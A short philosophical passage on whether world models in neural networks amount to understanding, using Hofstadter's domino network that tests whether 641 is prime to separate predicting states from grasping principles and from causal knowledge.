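*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) argues that a model can represent states of the world and how they change without the insight that explains them. An example by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter illustrates the difference. A huge network of dominoes is set up to test whether 641 is prime, and one stretch will fall only if the network finds a divisor. An observer asks why a certain domino in that stretch never falls. One correct answer is that the domino before it never falls, but a better answer is that 641 is prime.

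A perfect simulator of the dominoes would predict every fall but could still give only the first answer. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, it would represent the state of the dominoes without the principle behind their arrangement. Their view is compatible with Gupta and Pruthi's because both imply that a world model can fall short of full understanding. Beckmann and Queloz add that some networks have also learned principles.

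Cases like this are stronger evidence against human-like understanding than against causal knowledge. Even if the simulator had no concept of a prime number, it could predict which dominoes would stay standing if somebody removed one near the start, and that is knowledge of what an intervention would do.
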